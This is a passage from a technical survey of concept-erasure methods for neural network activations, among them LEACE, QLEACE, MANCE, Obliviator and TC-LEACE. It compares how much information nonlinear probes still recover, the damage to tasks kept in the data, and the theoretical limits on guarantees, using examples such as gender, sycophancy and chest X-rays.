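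EleutherAI saw this in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It calls this backfiring, and suggests using Oracle LEACE only on the activations of a frozen model, which cannot learn to use the traces. Ordinary LEACE and mean projection can't add information about the concept, because they compute the edited activation from the original one without using the label.

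Matching covariances does not prevent backfiring. Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE, which moves every class to a shared mean and covariance, with the covariance chosen to minimise the total movement. In the failing case, the shared standard deviations are 2 and 1, halfway between those of the two classes. The mean squared change is 3, compared with 6 for moving one class onto the other.

Quirke and Belrose tested QLEACE on images by training new networks to recognise the classes it was meant to hide. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by description length, which is lower when a network learns the labels from fewer examples. On normalised images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, description length for a simple feedforward network rose from 7.14 on unedited images to 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a more sophisticated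 network, it was 5.09 on unedited images and 5.20 after LEACE, but fell to 1.67 after QLEACE. They attribute this fall to the fixed range of pixel values, which means that all images fit in a box. QLEACE stretches and tilts the box differently for each class, and a flexible network can learn the shapes.

They also built a version that applies the same projection to every image, deleting the directions in which the class covariances differ most. This can't add label information, but in most cases the edited images were still easier to learn from than images edited with LEACE alone, perhaps because deleting high-variance directions helps training in general.

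A label-dependent edit is safe if it makes the classes' complete distributions equal, because then no trace of the concept remains. *MUtE* (2026) aims for this by using a separate invertible map for each class to reach one shared distribution. An edit backfires when it matches only means or covariances and the label affects the rest of the distribution. Singh and colleagues replaced the true label with a prediction made from the activation, so the edit can't add information about the concept, but it may still make existing information easier to extract.

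### Concepts that take several forms

Modeling each class as a normal distribution works poorly when a concept appears differently in different contexts. Suppose half the inputs are on one topic and half on another, and the concept is equally common in both. The concept shifts activations by (2, 0) in the first topic and by (0, 2) in the second. A third coordinate clearly shows the topic. Over all inputs, the mean difference in the first two coordinates is (1, 1).

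Projecting out (1, 1) makes the overall means equal, but inputs with the concept still differ from those without it by (1, −1) in the first topic and (−1, 1) in the second. If activations otherwise vary normally with variance 1 in each direction, a probe that first reads the topic is still about 76% accurate, down from 84% before the edit. Comparing covariances would reveal the problem, because the remaining coordinate along (1, −1) is correlated with the topic coordinate only for inputs with the concept.

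Abdullaev and colleagues model each class as a mixture of several normal distributions instead of one. The exact transport map between two mixtures has no general formula, so they approximate it by grouping each class's activations into clusters and matching the clusters across classes with optimal transport. One cluster can have several partial matches. The edit for a new input is a weighted average of the mean differences between paired clusters, with more weight on clusters near that input and on strong matches. In the two-topic example, if the topics are well separated, the edit is (2, 0) for one topic and (0, 2) for the other.

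The method was designed for steering, but Abdullaev and colleagues note that it can also project out the local direction. That would remove the concept within each topic of the example. However, because the direction varies from input to input, the method doesn't guarantee equal overall class averages afterwards, as mean projection does. It also assumes that matched clusters have the same covariance, which is the shifted-copies assumption applied to each pair of clusters.

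A covariance check can also miss clusters. Suppose that after the edit, a coordinate without the concept is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. With the concept, it forms two equally large, narrow clusters around 0.995 and −0.995, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean and variance are still 0 and 1, so no quadratic probe helps. But predicting that the concept is present when the absolute value is between 0.80 and 1.21, and absent otherwise, is right about 88% of the time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) targets such differences by training a projection to make the complete class distributions indistinguishable.

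### Checks on held-out activations

Some problems can be detected before the edit. If examples with the concept mostly concern one topic, δ will partly point in that topic's direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic cluster. It used a close variant of the mean difference, the average for the target concept minus the average of all class averages. This variant's cosine similarity with the topic direction rose to 0.849, where 1 means the same direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic component restored the score.

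Erasure with such a vector would equalize the class averages on the skewed examples used for fitting, but it would fail on balanced data. If the rest of the vector were the concept itself, at right angles to the topic, projecting out the whole vector would leave 85% of the concept's own mean difference in place. This is a good reason to compare δ with directions for topic, length and format, or to recompute it on examples balanced for them.

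The natural next step after the edit is to compare the class covariances on examples not used to fit it. Avitan and colleagues calculate Σ₁ − Σ₀ after LEACE, take the two eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project them out. Removing two directions worked best in their experiments, but the covariances of two classes can differ in more than two directions, even though their means differ in only one. The eigenvalues measure absolute differences, so they favour directions in which activations vary a lot. Whitening the edited activations first, with the deleted direction left out, ranks the remaining directions by relative difference, which is what a probe can use.

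If two equally common classes are normally distributed along a direction with the same mean, a classifier using only that direction can reach about 58% accuracy when the ratio of their variances is 2, 68% when it is 5 and 75% when it is 10. In high dimensions, a search for the largest ratio will find one above 1 even if the true variances are equal. In a sample of 10,000 from a 768-dimensional distribution whose true variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest and largest sample variances are about 0.52 and 1.63. A fair test therefore uses one half of the held-out examples to find the directions and the other half to measure the ratios.

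Detecting differences spread thinly over many directions takes a pooled test, such as a quadratic probe on the leading principal components. Another option, used by Pham and colleagues, is to project activations onto random directions and apply a nonlinear function, which turns differences in spread into differences in averages. A simple version draws random directions r and compares the class averages of |r·X′|, where X′ is the edited activation. In the failing case, the average absolute position along (1, −1) is 1.78 with the concept and 0.80 without it. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every linear score but 0.73 for this absolute value.

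To look for a concept that takes several forms, one can cluster the edited activations without using the labels. If the edit worked, each cluster should contain the same share of inputs with the concept and have equal averages for the two classes. Small clusters will show some differences by chance, and the standard error of a mean difference gives the expected size of those differences.

A kernel test can in principle detect any remaining difference. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, for suitable kernels, is zero over the whole population exactly when the edited activation and the label are independent. A kernel scores how similar two activations are. For a binary label, HSIC compares the average similarity of pairs with the same label to that of pairs with different labels. The estimate varies by chance in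 a finite sample, so the test must compare the observed value with values from many random shufflings of the labels. The result also depends on the kernel's width, the distance beyond which two activations no longer count as similar. In the two-cluster example, a kernel much wider than the clusters would blur them together and could easily miss the difference.

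## Measuring what nonlinear probes still recover

Comparing averages, covariances or clusters finds only differences in those properties. A nonlinear probe can detect many kinds of difference at once and gives a single accuracy, so researchers usually use one to compare erasers. They edit the activations, train a new probe on some of them, and measure its accuracy on examples not used to fit the eraser or the probe. The leakage is this accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

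Setting every activation to zero would also bring the leakage to zero, so researchers have to measure damage too. They pick control concepts that should survive, such as profession when the edit removes gender, and train probes for them before and after the edit. Avitan and colleagues allow the accuracy of these control probes to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. An iterative eraser produces a series of edits, and later edits usually leave less leakage but do more damage. Avitan and colleagues report the edit with the least leakage within the limit. If every edit exceeds the limit, they leave that setting out of the eraser's average, so an average over few settings may be low only because the hard ones are missing.

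Accuracy can hide the leakage of a rare concept. Suppose 2% of inputs have the concept and a probe can pick out a group in which 40% do. Although that is twenty times the base rate, "absent" is still the best guess for every input in the group, so the probe is no more accurate than always guessing "absent". AUROC would show the leakage because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Old classifiers and weak probes

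The probe has to be trained after the edit, because an edit can break an existing classifier without removing any information about the concept. In the running example, the best classifier gives the two coordinates weights of 1 and 9 and is right 85% of the time. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of every activation, this classifier labels every activation "concept present" and its accuracy drops to 50%. A new probe trained on the edited activations is again right 85% of the time.

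Elazar and Goldberg found the same problem in trained models in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained text encoders against a classifier that predicted traits of the writer, such as race or age, until the classifier did little better than chance. A new classifier trained on the finished encoder's output could still predict those traits. The adversarially trained BERT in the biography experiment failed in the same way.

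New probes can also miss information that remains. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained a four-layer network to erase gender, then tried to read gender from its output. Small neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions first, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had been there in a form the networks had trouble learning.

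Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy among ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings). They also check accuracy on the training examples. If a flexible probe can't fit those, the classes probably overlap. A good fit doesn't show that the classes are separate, though, because a flexible enough probe can memorise almost any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space.

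### Thirteen models and three concepts

Avitan and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They took activations from the middle layer and removed three concepts in turn:

- sycophancy, with answer preference as the control;
- gender in the short biographies, with profession as the control;
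- an annotation of whether a response is safe, with helpfulness as the control.

Each of the 39 settings had 7,200 examples for fitting and 2,400 for testing. The probe was a neural network with 128 hidden units. The table shows the average leakage when damage to the control was at most 3 points. "At chance" means within half a point of the majority guess.

| Eraser | Leakage (points) | Settings at chance |
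|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance correction | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| LEACE, covariance correction, then MANCE | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The covariance correction projects out the two directions in which the class covariances differ most after LEACE. The comparison did not include mean projection, but a sufficiently powerful probe would recover as much of the concept after mean projection as after LEACE.

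The averages conceal large differences between concepts. These are the probe's accuracies averaged over the 13 models, with up to 5 points of damage allowed for the full method:

| Concept | Majority guess | LEACE | With covariance correction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety annotation | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

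LEACE alone made the averages equal, but this hid sycophancy from the nonlinear probe in only four of the 13 models. In Mistral-7B, the probe still detected it with 92% accuracy. LEACE with the covariance correction, which is still a linear projection, brought the probe to chance in 12 models. Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear erasers is therefore roughly true only if the correction is included. Removing two more directions usually brought the measured leakage close to zero.

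Gender was the hardest concept to remove. The covariance correction didn't reduce the probe's accuracy on gender to chance in any model. The full method did so in only 3 of 13 models when it was allowed to lower the profession probe's accuracy by at most 1 point, and in 12 when it was allowed 5 points. Accuracy after LEACE also varied widely between models. For example, the probe predicted gender with 89% accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B but no better than chance in Gemma-3-12B.

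That last result was a false negative. When the researchers added the covariance correction on Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.6%. The rise is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error with 2,400 test examples is about 1 point. Deleting two more directions can't add information about gender, so the earlier probe must have missed some. Probes may also have missed information in other results in these tables where accuracy was at chance.

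The figures for iterative erasers are also slightly optimistic. Avitan and colleagues pick the best edit by its leakage on the test examples, so a method that produces 60 edits has 60 chances to do well by luck, while LEACE has only one.

### How MANCE works

MANCE is based on the idea that real activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full activation space. For the sycophancy data, Avitan and colleagues estimate the manifold's dimension at 34 to 53, while the models' activations have 896 to 5,376 entries. They hypothesise that an edit that stays close to the manifold damages other concepts less than an equally effective edit that leaves it.

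MANCE trains a neural network to predict the concept and then repeats the following steps for each activation:

1. Calculate the gradient of the network's prediction, the direction in which a small movement changes the prediction fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. These directions approximate the surface nearby.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
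4. Replace the activation x with x − λ(x·u)u. The factor λ is as large as possible without moving the activation further than a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours, up to a maximum of 64.

The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds. With λ = 1, the last step would delete the component along u. The average λ was about 29, so a typical edit pushes that component far past zero. In practice, each round moves most activations a short distance that depends on how close their neighbours are.

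To test the hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues built a version that starts from the same LEACE and covariance steps but follows the whole gradient. With 3 points of damage allowed, it had 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within that limit in only 30 settings. This suggests that the constraint helps, but the unconstrained version also used λ = 29.31 for every input, with no limit on distance, so some of its damage may have come from steps that were too long.

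The unconstrained version also casts doubt on some of the good results for sycophancy. On Mistral-7B, the probe was at chance after the covariance correction but reached 92% after the unconstrained edits that followed. Those edits use only the corrected activations, so they can't restore information about sycophancy that the correction removed. Unless the 92% comes from a stage before the correction, the correction left that information in place and the probe failed to detect it.

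The full method's score depends on the same small probe. The network that guides the edits has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps, while the probe that measures leakage has 128 and trains for at most 200. A fairer test would use stronger probes of other kinds, such as the support vector machine that recovered the concept after the four-layer eraser was applied.

MANCE is also much slower than a fixed projection. On one set of biographies, it took about 475 seconds on a fast GPU, including the preliminary steps, compared with 3.7 seconds for LEACE and 7.3 seconds for LEACE with the covariance correction. Editing a new input requires searching the stored original activations, which is a problem if the edit is meant to avoid keeping them.

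In a test on photographs of faces, the full method reduced leakage of the concept "male" to zero when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with it. When the controls were the five most correlated attributes, including lipstick and heavy makeup, the method left 37 points of leakage even with 5 points of damage allowed, which was no better than LEACE.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

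Kernel methods are a more direct way to extend linear erasure to nonlinear probes. A kernel corresponds to a list of features, possibly infinitely long, calculated from the activation. A linear probe on those features is a nonlinear probe on the activation, so one can try to block nonlinear probes by erasing the concept linearly from the features. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this for R-LACE in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*. They blocked the nonlinear probe they erased against, but other nonlinear probes could still recover the concept.

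For example, mean projection in the earlier case with unequal covariances left a single coordinate t, with mean 0 in both classes and variance 5 with the concept and 1 without it. If the features are t and t², the class means are (0, 5) and (0, 1). They differ only in the second feature, so linear erasure deletes it and outputs (t, 0). No linear probe can recover the concept from this output, but t is unchanged, so a nonlinear probe can square it again and still be right 68% of the time.

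Akbari and colleagues explain that linearly erasing a concept from a kernel's features blocks only probes that are linear in those features. It would remove all information about the concept if the features were approximately normally distributed, but nothing ensures that they are. Protection against one kernel is also weak evidence of protection against others. In the earlier example with two narrow clusters, both classes had the same mean and variance, so erasure with a quadratic kernel would remove nothing, yet a rule based on distance from zero was right 88% of the time.

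### Making the edited classes indistinguishable

Calculating the features after the edit avoids the first of these problems. The aim is then an edited activation whose features have the same average in both classes, which rules out recovering the concept by squaring a coordinate that the edit left alone. The squared distance between these averages is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2=\big\|\,E[\varphi(X')\mid Z=1]-E[\varphi(X')\mid Z=0]\,\big\|^2$$

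Here X′ is the edited activation and φ(X′) is its list of features. This quantity is again the squared length of a mean difference, but computed on the features instead of the coordinates. With a Gaussian kernel, its value over the whole population is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions. For a binary concept, the independence measure HSIC equals this quantity times a constant, provided that the label kernel only checks whether two labels match.

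*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* describes L-EOPARD, which uses gradient descent to search for the orthogonal projection with the lowest MMD, a measure of how much the classes' distributions differ. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Because the minimisation is approximate, it doesn't make the class means exactly equal, so a second version starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE, which for a binary concept is mean projection.

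A projection is practical because it applies to new inputs with one matrix multiplication, keeps the activation's original format, and can't scramble information into a form that is harder to find. However, it can only delete whole directions. If the classes differ a little in every direction, as in the example where 767 small differences in variance added up to 82% accuracy, hiding the concept would require deleting most of the activation.

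Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a small neural network instead of a projection. In outline, it trains the network to minimise

HSIC(X′, Z) − a·HSIC(X′, X) − b·HSIC(X′, Y),

where Y is the label of a task worth preserving and a and b are weights. The first term is smallest when the edited activation is independent of the concept. The other two reward it for remaining related to the original activation and to the task, and the task term drops out if no task labels are available. After each round of training, Obliviator solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the network's output that relate strongly to the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the concept. Those functions become the input for a new network in the next round. The researchers divide the work in this way because training a single network reduced leakage for a while and then stalled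 before reaching chance.

Obliviator brought even the best of the ten probes close to chance at predicting gender from biographies and dialect from tweets. The best competing methods left the best probe 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. On unmodified BERT activations, Obliviator took about 160 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 60%, and another 320 seconds to reach chance. On a fine-tuned BERT, the whole process took 70 to 100 minutes.

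In Akbari and colleagues' test with tweets, removing information about dialect hurt sentiment prediction more when dialect and sentiment were correlated. The removal reduced accuracy at predicting dialect to 55%. Accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when the two were unrelated, but from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of happy tweets and only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

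Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input. A new classifier can be trained on the new size, but a language model's next layer only works with the original size, so the method suits published or shared activations better than edits inside a running model.

### Why the results for Obliviator differ

Obliviator looks much weaker in the comparison by Avitan and colleagues. With 5 points of damage allowed, it did not bring gender to chance in any of the 13 models, and on Mistral-7B it left 24.6 points. This is probably mainly because the stopping rules differ. Akbari and colleagues continue erasing until the probes are near chance and then report the remaining task accuracy, whereas Avitan and colleagues count only edits that stay within the damage limit.

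The data and the amount of training also differed. Akbari and colleagues used a much larger set of biographies and chose settings for each dataset. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 examples and one fixed configuration, and their timed run of Obliviator lasted 24 seconds. The smaller dataset and a faster GPU explain some of the difference in run time, but the run may also have ended too early. Their summaries of Obliviator also conflict. One gives an average leakage of 0.0 over the 13 settings within the 3-point limit, and another gives 4.0 over all 39. The results for individual settings match the 4.0 figure.

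Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested Obliviator and L-EOPARD differently, compressing all activations to 128 dimensions and selecting edits by how well they blocked a linear probe. They measured damage by worst-group accuracy, which is the task accuracy for the combination of task label and concept label where it is lowest. When they removed gender from biographies of surgeons and nurses, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 59.5% with both LEACE and L-EOPARD, and to 58.2% with Obliviator.

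This comparison does not measure how well the nonlinear methods serve their main purpose, because an edit that only equalises the averages already passes the linear test. L-EOPARD matched LEACE to two decimal places on three of the four datasets, probably because Pont and Garth chose the passing edit that best preserved the task. That choice favours versions of L-EOPARD that delete little beyond the mean difference. Their timings are still useful. LEACE took a few hundredths of a second, L-EOPARD 11 to 132 seconds and Obliviator 2 to 93 seconds.

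### Why no general eraser can come with a guarantee

All these tests share a limitation that better probes can't remove. An activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Suppose part of it is a random string r, and another part is a single bit

b = Z ⊕ F(k, r),

where k is a secret key and ⊕ means that b is Z if F(k, r) is 0 and the opposite of Z if it is 1. F is a pseudorandom function, which means that nobody without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips in any practical amount of time. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, and much of modern encryption depends on them. Anyone with the key can recover Z every time. To anyone else, b looks like a coin flip that has nothing to do with Z.

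An eraser meant to work on any activations should remove the concept and keep all unrelated information. Such an eraser could be given two datasets, one where b is the encrypted concept and one where b is an independent coin flip. In the second dataset, it should keep both r and b. If it runs in a practical amount of time, it can't distinguish the two datasets, so it will also keep r and b in the first, where anyone with the key can recover the concept. To be safe, it would have to delete everything that might be a ciphertext, including a lot of unrelated information.

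This argument also applies to measures such as HSIC. With a suitable kernel, HSIC over the whole population would be above zero for the encrypted concept, but detecting that would take an impractical number of examples. Akbari and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that any dependence between activation and concept is smooth, so that nearby activations tend to have similar labels, which encryption is designed to prevent.

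There is little reason to expect ordinary training to encrypt concepts, but unencrypted information can also be hard to find. Suppose the activation contains 768 random bits, and the concept is present when an odd number of 20 particular bits are 1. Knowing any 19 of those bits doesn't help predict whether the concept is present, and there are about 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 bits from 768, so a neural network would almost certainly do no better than chance. However, someone who suspected a rule of this kind could find the 20 bits from fewer than a thousand examples by treating each one as an equation. That method would fail if some of the labels were wrong, and no efficient method is known for that case.

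This matters most for erasers that train a flexible network to defeat probes. A probe's accuracy falls whether the network removes the concept or only makes it harder to learn. The four-layer network had only made the concept harder to learn, since a support vector machine could still recover it when small neural networks could not. A guarantee against every possible probe therefore needs an assumption about the activations. For example, if the two classes are shifted copies of one distribution, mean projection is already enough.

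## Removing a concept that is correlated with a task worth keeping

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest tube, so an X-ray that shows a tube usually shows a collapsed lung too. In the hospital data that He and colleagues studied, 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A hospital may want to remove information about tubes from the activations it shares. But the mean difference between the activations for X-rays with and without a tube points partly from healthy lungs towards collapsed ones, so projecting it out also removes some of the information that helps diagnose a collapsed lung.

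### What the mean difference picks up

Let Y be the task label, again 0 or 1. Write π₁ for the share of inputs with the concept that have Y = 1, and π₀ for the same share among inputs without it. Their difference, β = π₁ − π₀, measures the association between concept and task. It is 0.77 for the X-rays. Splitting each class average by task label gives

δ = π₁c₁ + (1 − π₁)c₀ + βt,

where c₁ and c₀ are the mean differences between inputs with and without the concept when Y = 1 and when Y = 0, and t is the mean difference between the two task labels among inputs without the concept. The first two terms are the concept's own signal. The last is task signal, and it grows with the association.

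Suppose the task shifts the first coordinate by 2 and the concept shifts the second by 2. Half of the inputs have the concept, π₁ is 75% and π₀ is 25%. Then β is 0.5 and δ = (0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 2). Mean projection and LEACE both keep only the value of 2x₁ − x₂.

| Task label | Concept label | Share of inputs | Average activation | Average of 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | (1, 1) | 1 |
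| 1 | 0 | 12.5% | (1, −1) | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | (−1, 1) | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The surviving value averages 0 both with and without the concept, as intended. But among inputs with the same task label, it averages 2 higher for those without the concept. The concept can therefore still be read within a task group, which is called conditional leakage. If activations within each of the four groups vary normally with variance 1 in each coordinate, the surviving value has an AUROC for the concept of 0.51 overall and, with its sign reversed, 0.74 within a task group. The edit also lowers task accuracy, from 84% with a threshold on the first coordinate to 73% with the best threshold on the surviving value.

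### Why no edit can do both

One might hope for a better edit that equalises the concept averages overall and within each task group. Suppose an edit does equalise them within each group. Any linear score then has one average, g₁, for all inputs with Y = 1 and another, g₀, for all inputs with Y = 0, whatever their concept label. Inputs with the concept average π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀, and inputs without it average π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀. Subtracting gives

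β(g₁ − g₀).

Overall linear guardedness requires this to be zero for every linear score. If β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so no linear score separates the averages of the two task labels. Therefore, when concept and task are associated, an edit that provides both kinds of guardedness leaves no linear task signal.

He and colleagues prove this and a counterpart for perfect nonlinear erasure. If the edited activation is completely independent of the concept, any score that still carries task information depends on the concept within at least one task group. Earlier research on fair classification found an equivalent result. When two groups differ in how often they have the outcome, an informative score can't be independent of group membership both overall and among people with the same outcome.

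Conditional leakage can occur even without any association between the concept and the task. Mean projection and LEACE each remove a single direction, so if c₁ and c₀ point in different directions, at least one of them partly remains. This happens in the earlier example where the concept shifted activations differently in two topics, if topic is the task.

### Who pays for overall erasure

In the table, the surviving values of two inputs with the same concept label but different task labels differ by 4 on average. The average difference is only 2 between an input with both labels and an input with neither, and 6 between an input with only the concept label and an input with only the task label. In general, when the task separation is the same in both concept classes, overall guardedness multiplies it by 1 − β for pairs that follow the association and by 1 + β for pairs that go against it.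 Pairs that follow the association are more common, so linear readers usually lose more than they gain. For the X-rays, the separation between a collapsed lung with a tube and a healthy lung without one should shrink to 23% of what it was.

This makes it possible to predict the harm to the task before editing the model, using β and the AUROC of a task probe within each concept class. He and his colleagues tested the prediction on photographs of faces. They fixed 100 pairs of facial attributes in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the concept, and kept the 85 pairs for which every combination of labels had at least 100 images in each test set. The associations ranged from 0 to 0.68, and the strongest was between smiling and high cheekbones. Activations came from four vision models, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. No person appeared in more than one of the sets of photographs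 used to fit the eraser, train the attackers and test them.

The forecast covers the part of the loss that comes from comparing inputs with different concept labels. After LEACE, this part averaged 0.011 to 0.014 AUROC for linear task probes, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The forecast was off by about 0.003 on average, compared with 0.014 for a regression on the strength of association alone. Neural networks lost almost nothing, since the theorem on averages doesn't constrain them.

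Within task groups, attackers who knew the task label still detected the concept with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. Most of this is ordinary nonlinear leakage, and neural networks without the task label did about as well overall, so the result isn't strong support for the theory. Linear attackers are a fairer test. With CLIP, they reached an average of 0.58 within task groups, and 0.62 for the third of pairs with the strongest association between concept and task. Linear attackers also reach about 0.54 to 0.55 overall because of estimation error, so the conflict between removing the concept and keeping the task explains only a small part of the leakage on most of these pairs.

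### Erasing within task groups

If recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis, there is no benefit in hiding what it already implies about tubes. He and colleagues therefore derived task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which projects out c₁ and c₀ instead of δ in whitened coordinates. This removes at most two dimensions. Among affine edits that equalise the concept averages within each task group, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change. Fitting it requires both labels for the same inputs, but the same formula can then be applied to every input without either label.

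In the small example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0, 2). TC-LEACE removes that direction and keeps the value of x₁, so the task threshold still gives the right task label 84% of the time. The concept remains partly readable overall, with an AUROC of 0.71, but only because it correlates with the task. Knowing only the task label would give an AUROC of ½ + β/2 = 0.75.

The X-ray dataset contains 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. These are the AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The attacks on tube status use the better of logistic regression and a neural network, except in the last row.

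| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis probe's score by 0.176, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss by about three-quarters with nearly the same protection within each diagnosis. About 73% of LEACE's loss, or 0.128, came from comparisons between images with different tube status. The forecast for this part, made from unedited activations, was 0.146. Collapsed lungs that had been treated with a tube were easier to detect than untreated ones before LEACE, but harder to detect afterward. A recipient who can train a neural network has much less reason to prefer TC-LEACE,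 because LEACE lowered that network's score by only 0.021.

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best overall attack reached 0.804, below the 0.886 that someone could reach by knowing only the diagnosis. Yet an attacker could still tell apart patients with the same diagnosis. The overall attack score also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, because it includes what an attacker can infer from the diagnosis.

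The remaining linear leakage is mostly an estimation problem. Only 170 of the images show a tube without a collapsed lung, which leaves about 100 for estimating c₀ in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same activations they released, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE, but 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. Fitting the edits this way removes the estimation error, but a small effect of the conflict is still visible.

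The advantage of TC-LEACE over LEACE depends on how strongly the concept and the task are associated. On the faces, it removed about two-thirds of the predicted kind of loss for the most strongly associated pairs and made little difference in the middle third. It did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, where removing a second direction brings no benefit. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had set in advance.

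A label-dependent edit can make the concept easier to detect. On the X-rays, an existing method for medical images that works like Oracle LEACE raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944. Subtracting δ from every X-ray with a tube also subtracts the βt part. This is wrong when comparing patients with the same diagnosis, and it marks the X-rays that have tubes.

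### Keeping the covariance with a named task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. The method keeps overall linear guardedness while leaving the covariance between the activation and the task label unchanged. For a binary concept, it subtracts a multiple of δ, as LEACE does, but measures that multiple along a direction on which the two task classes have the same mean.

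In the example, the overall task averages differ by (2, 1). SPLINCE turns each activation into (2x₁ − x₂) times (⅔, ⅓), which leaves that difference unchanged. LEACE turns it into (2x₁ − x₂) times (0.44, −0.13), which shrinks the task difference in the first coordinate from 2 to 1.31. Both edits keep only the number 2x₁ − x₂, so the choice between them again makes no difference to the predictions of a linear model refitted without a penalty. Holstege and colleagues proved this in general for edits that delete the same directions. On the X-rays, the AUROCs of linear readers refitted after the two edits differed by at most 0.009.

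SPLINCE can help a frozen reader by keeping its average scores for the two task labels as far apart as before. It can also help a refitted reader with a strong penalty on its weights. Because SPLINCE preserves both the linear task signal and the overall guarantee by design, it must still leave conditional leakage when β isn't zero. It also needs the task's covariance and δ to point in different directions. If they are nearly parallel, preserving one while deleting the other requires very large changes to some activations.

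### Testing each task group separately

Pont and Garth trained a separate linear probe for the concept within each task class, on four datasets where the task and concept are strongly associated. In the first, the task is to identify the type of bird in a photograph, and the concept is whether the background is land or water. The second is the surgeon and nurse biographies. The third is a set of tweets with dialect as the concept, and the fourth is a set of online comments with toxicity as the task and mentions of gender as the concept. All the edits had passed an overall linear test. The figures are balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

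| Edit | Birds | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 99 | 62 | 52 |
| INLP | 61 | 78 | 34 | 30 |
| LEACE | 72 | 95 | 38 | 33 |
| R-LACE | 72 | 95 | 38 | 34 |
| SPLINCE | 72 | 95 | 38 | 33 |

After LEACE, a linear probe that knew the profession could still identify gender with about 97.5% balanced accuracy. The leakage is far greater than in the X-rays, probably because gender is so easy to read from these biographies that much of it remains when the edit removes only one mixture of gender and profession. INLP removes more of the representation, so it leaks less gender information.

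Overall erasure can also badly harm the task, as it did with the birds. In the training photographs, bird type and background agree 95% of the time, and worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. Pont and Garth's remedy trains a small network to separate task and concept before the erasure. With LEACE, it raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5% for the birds and 81.6% for the biographies, but leakage within professions stayed at 96.

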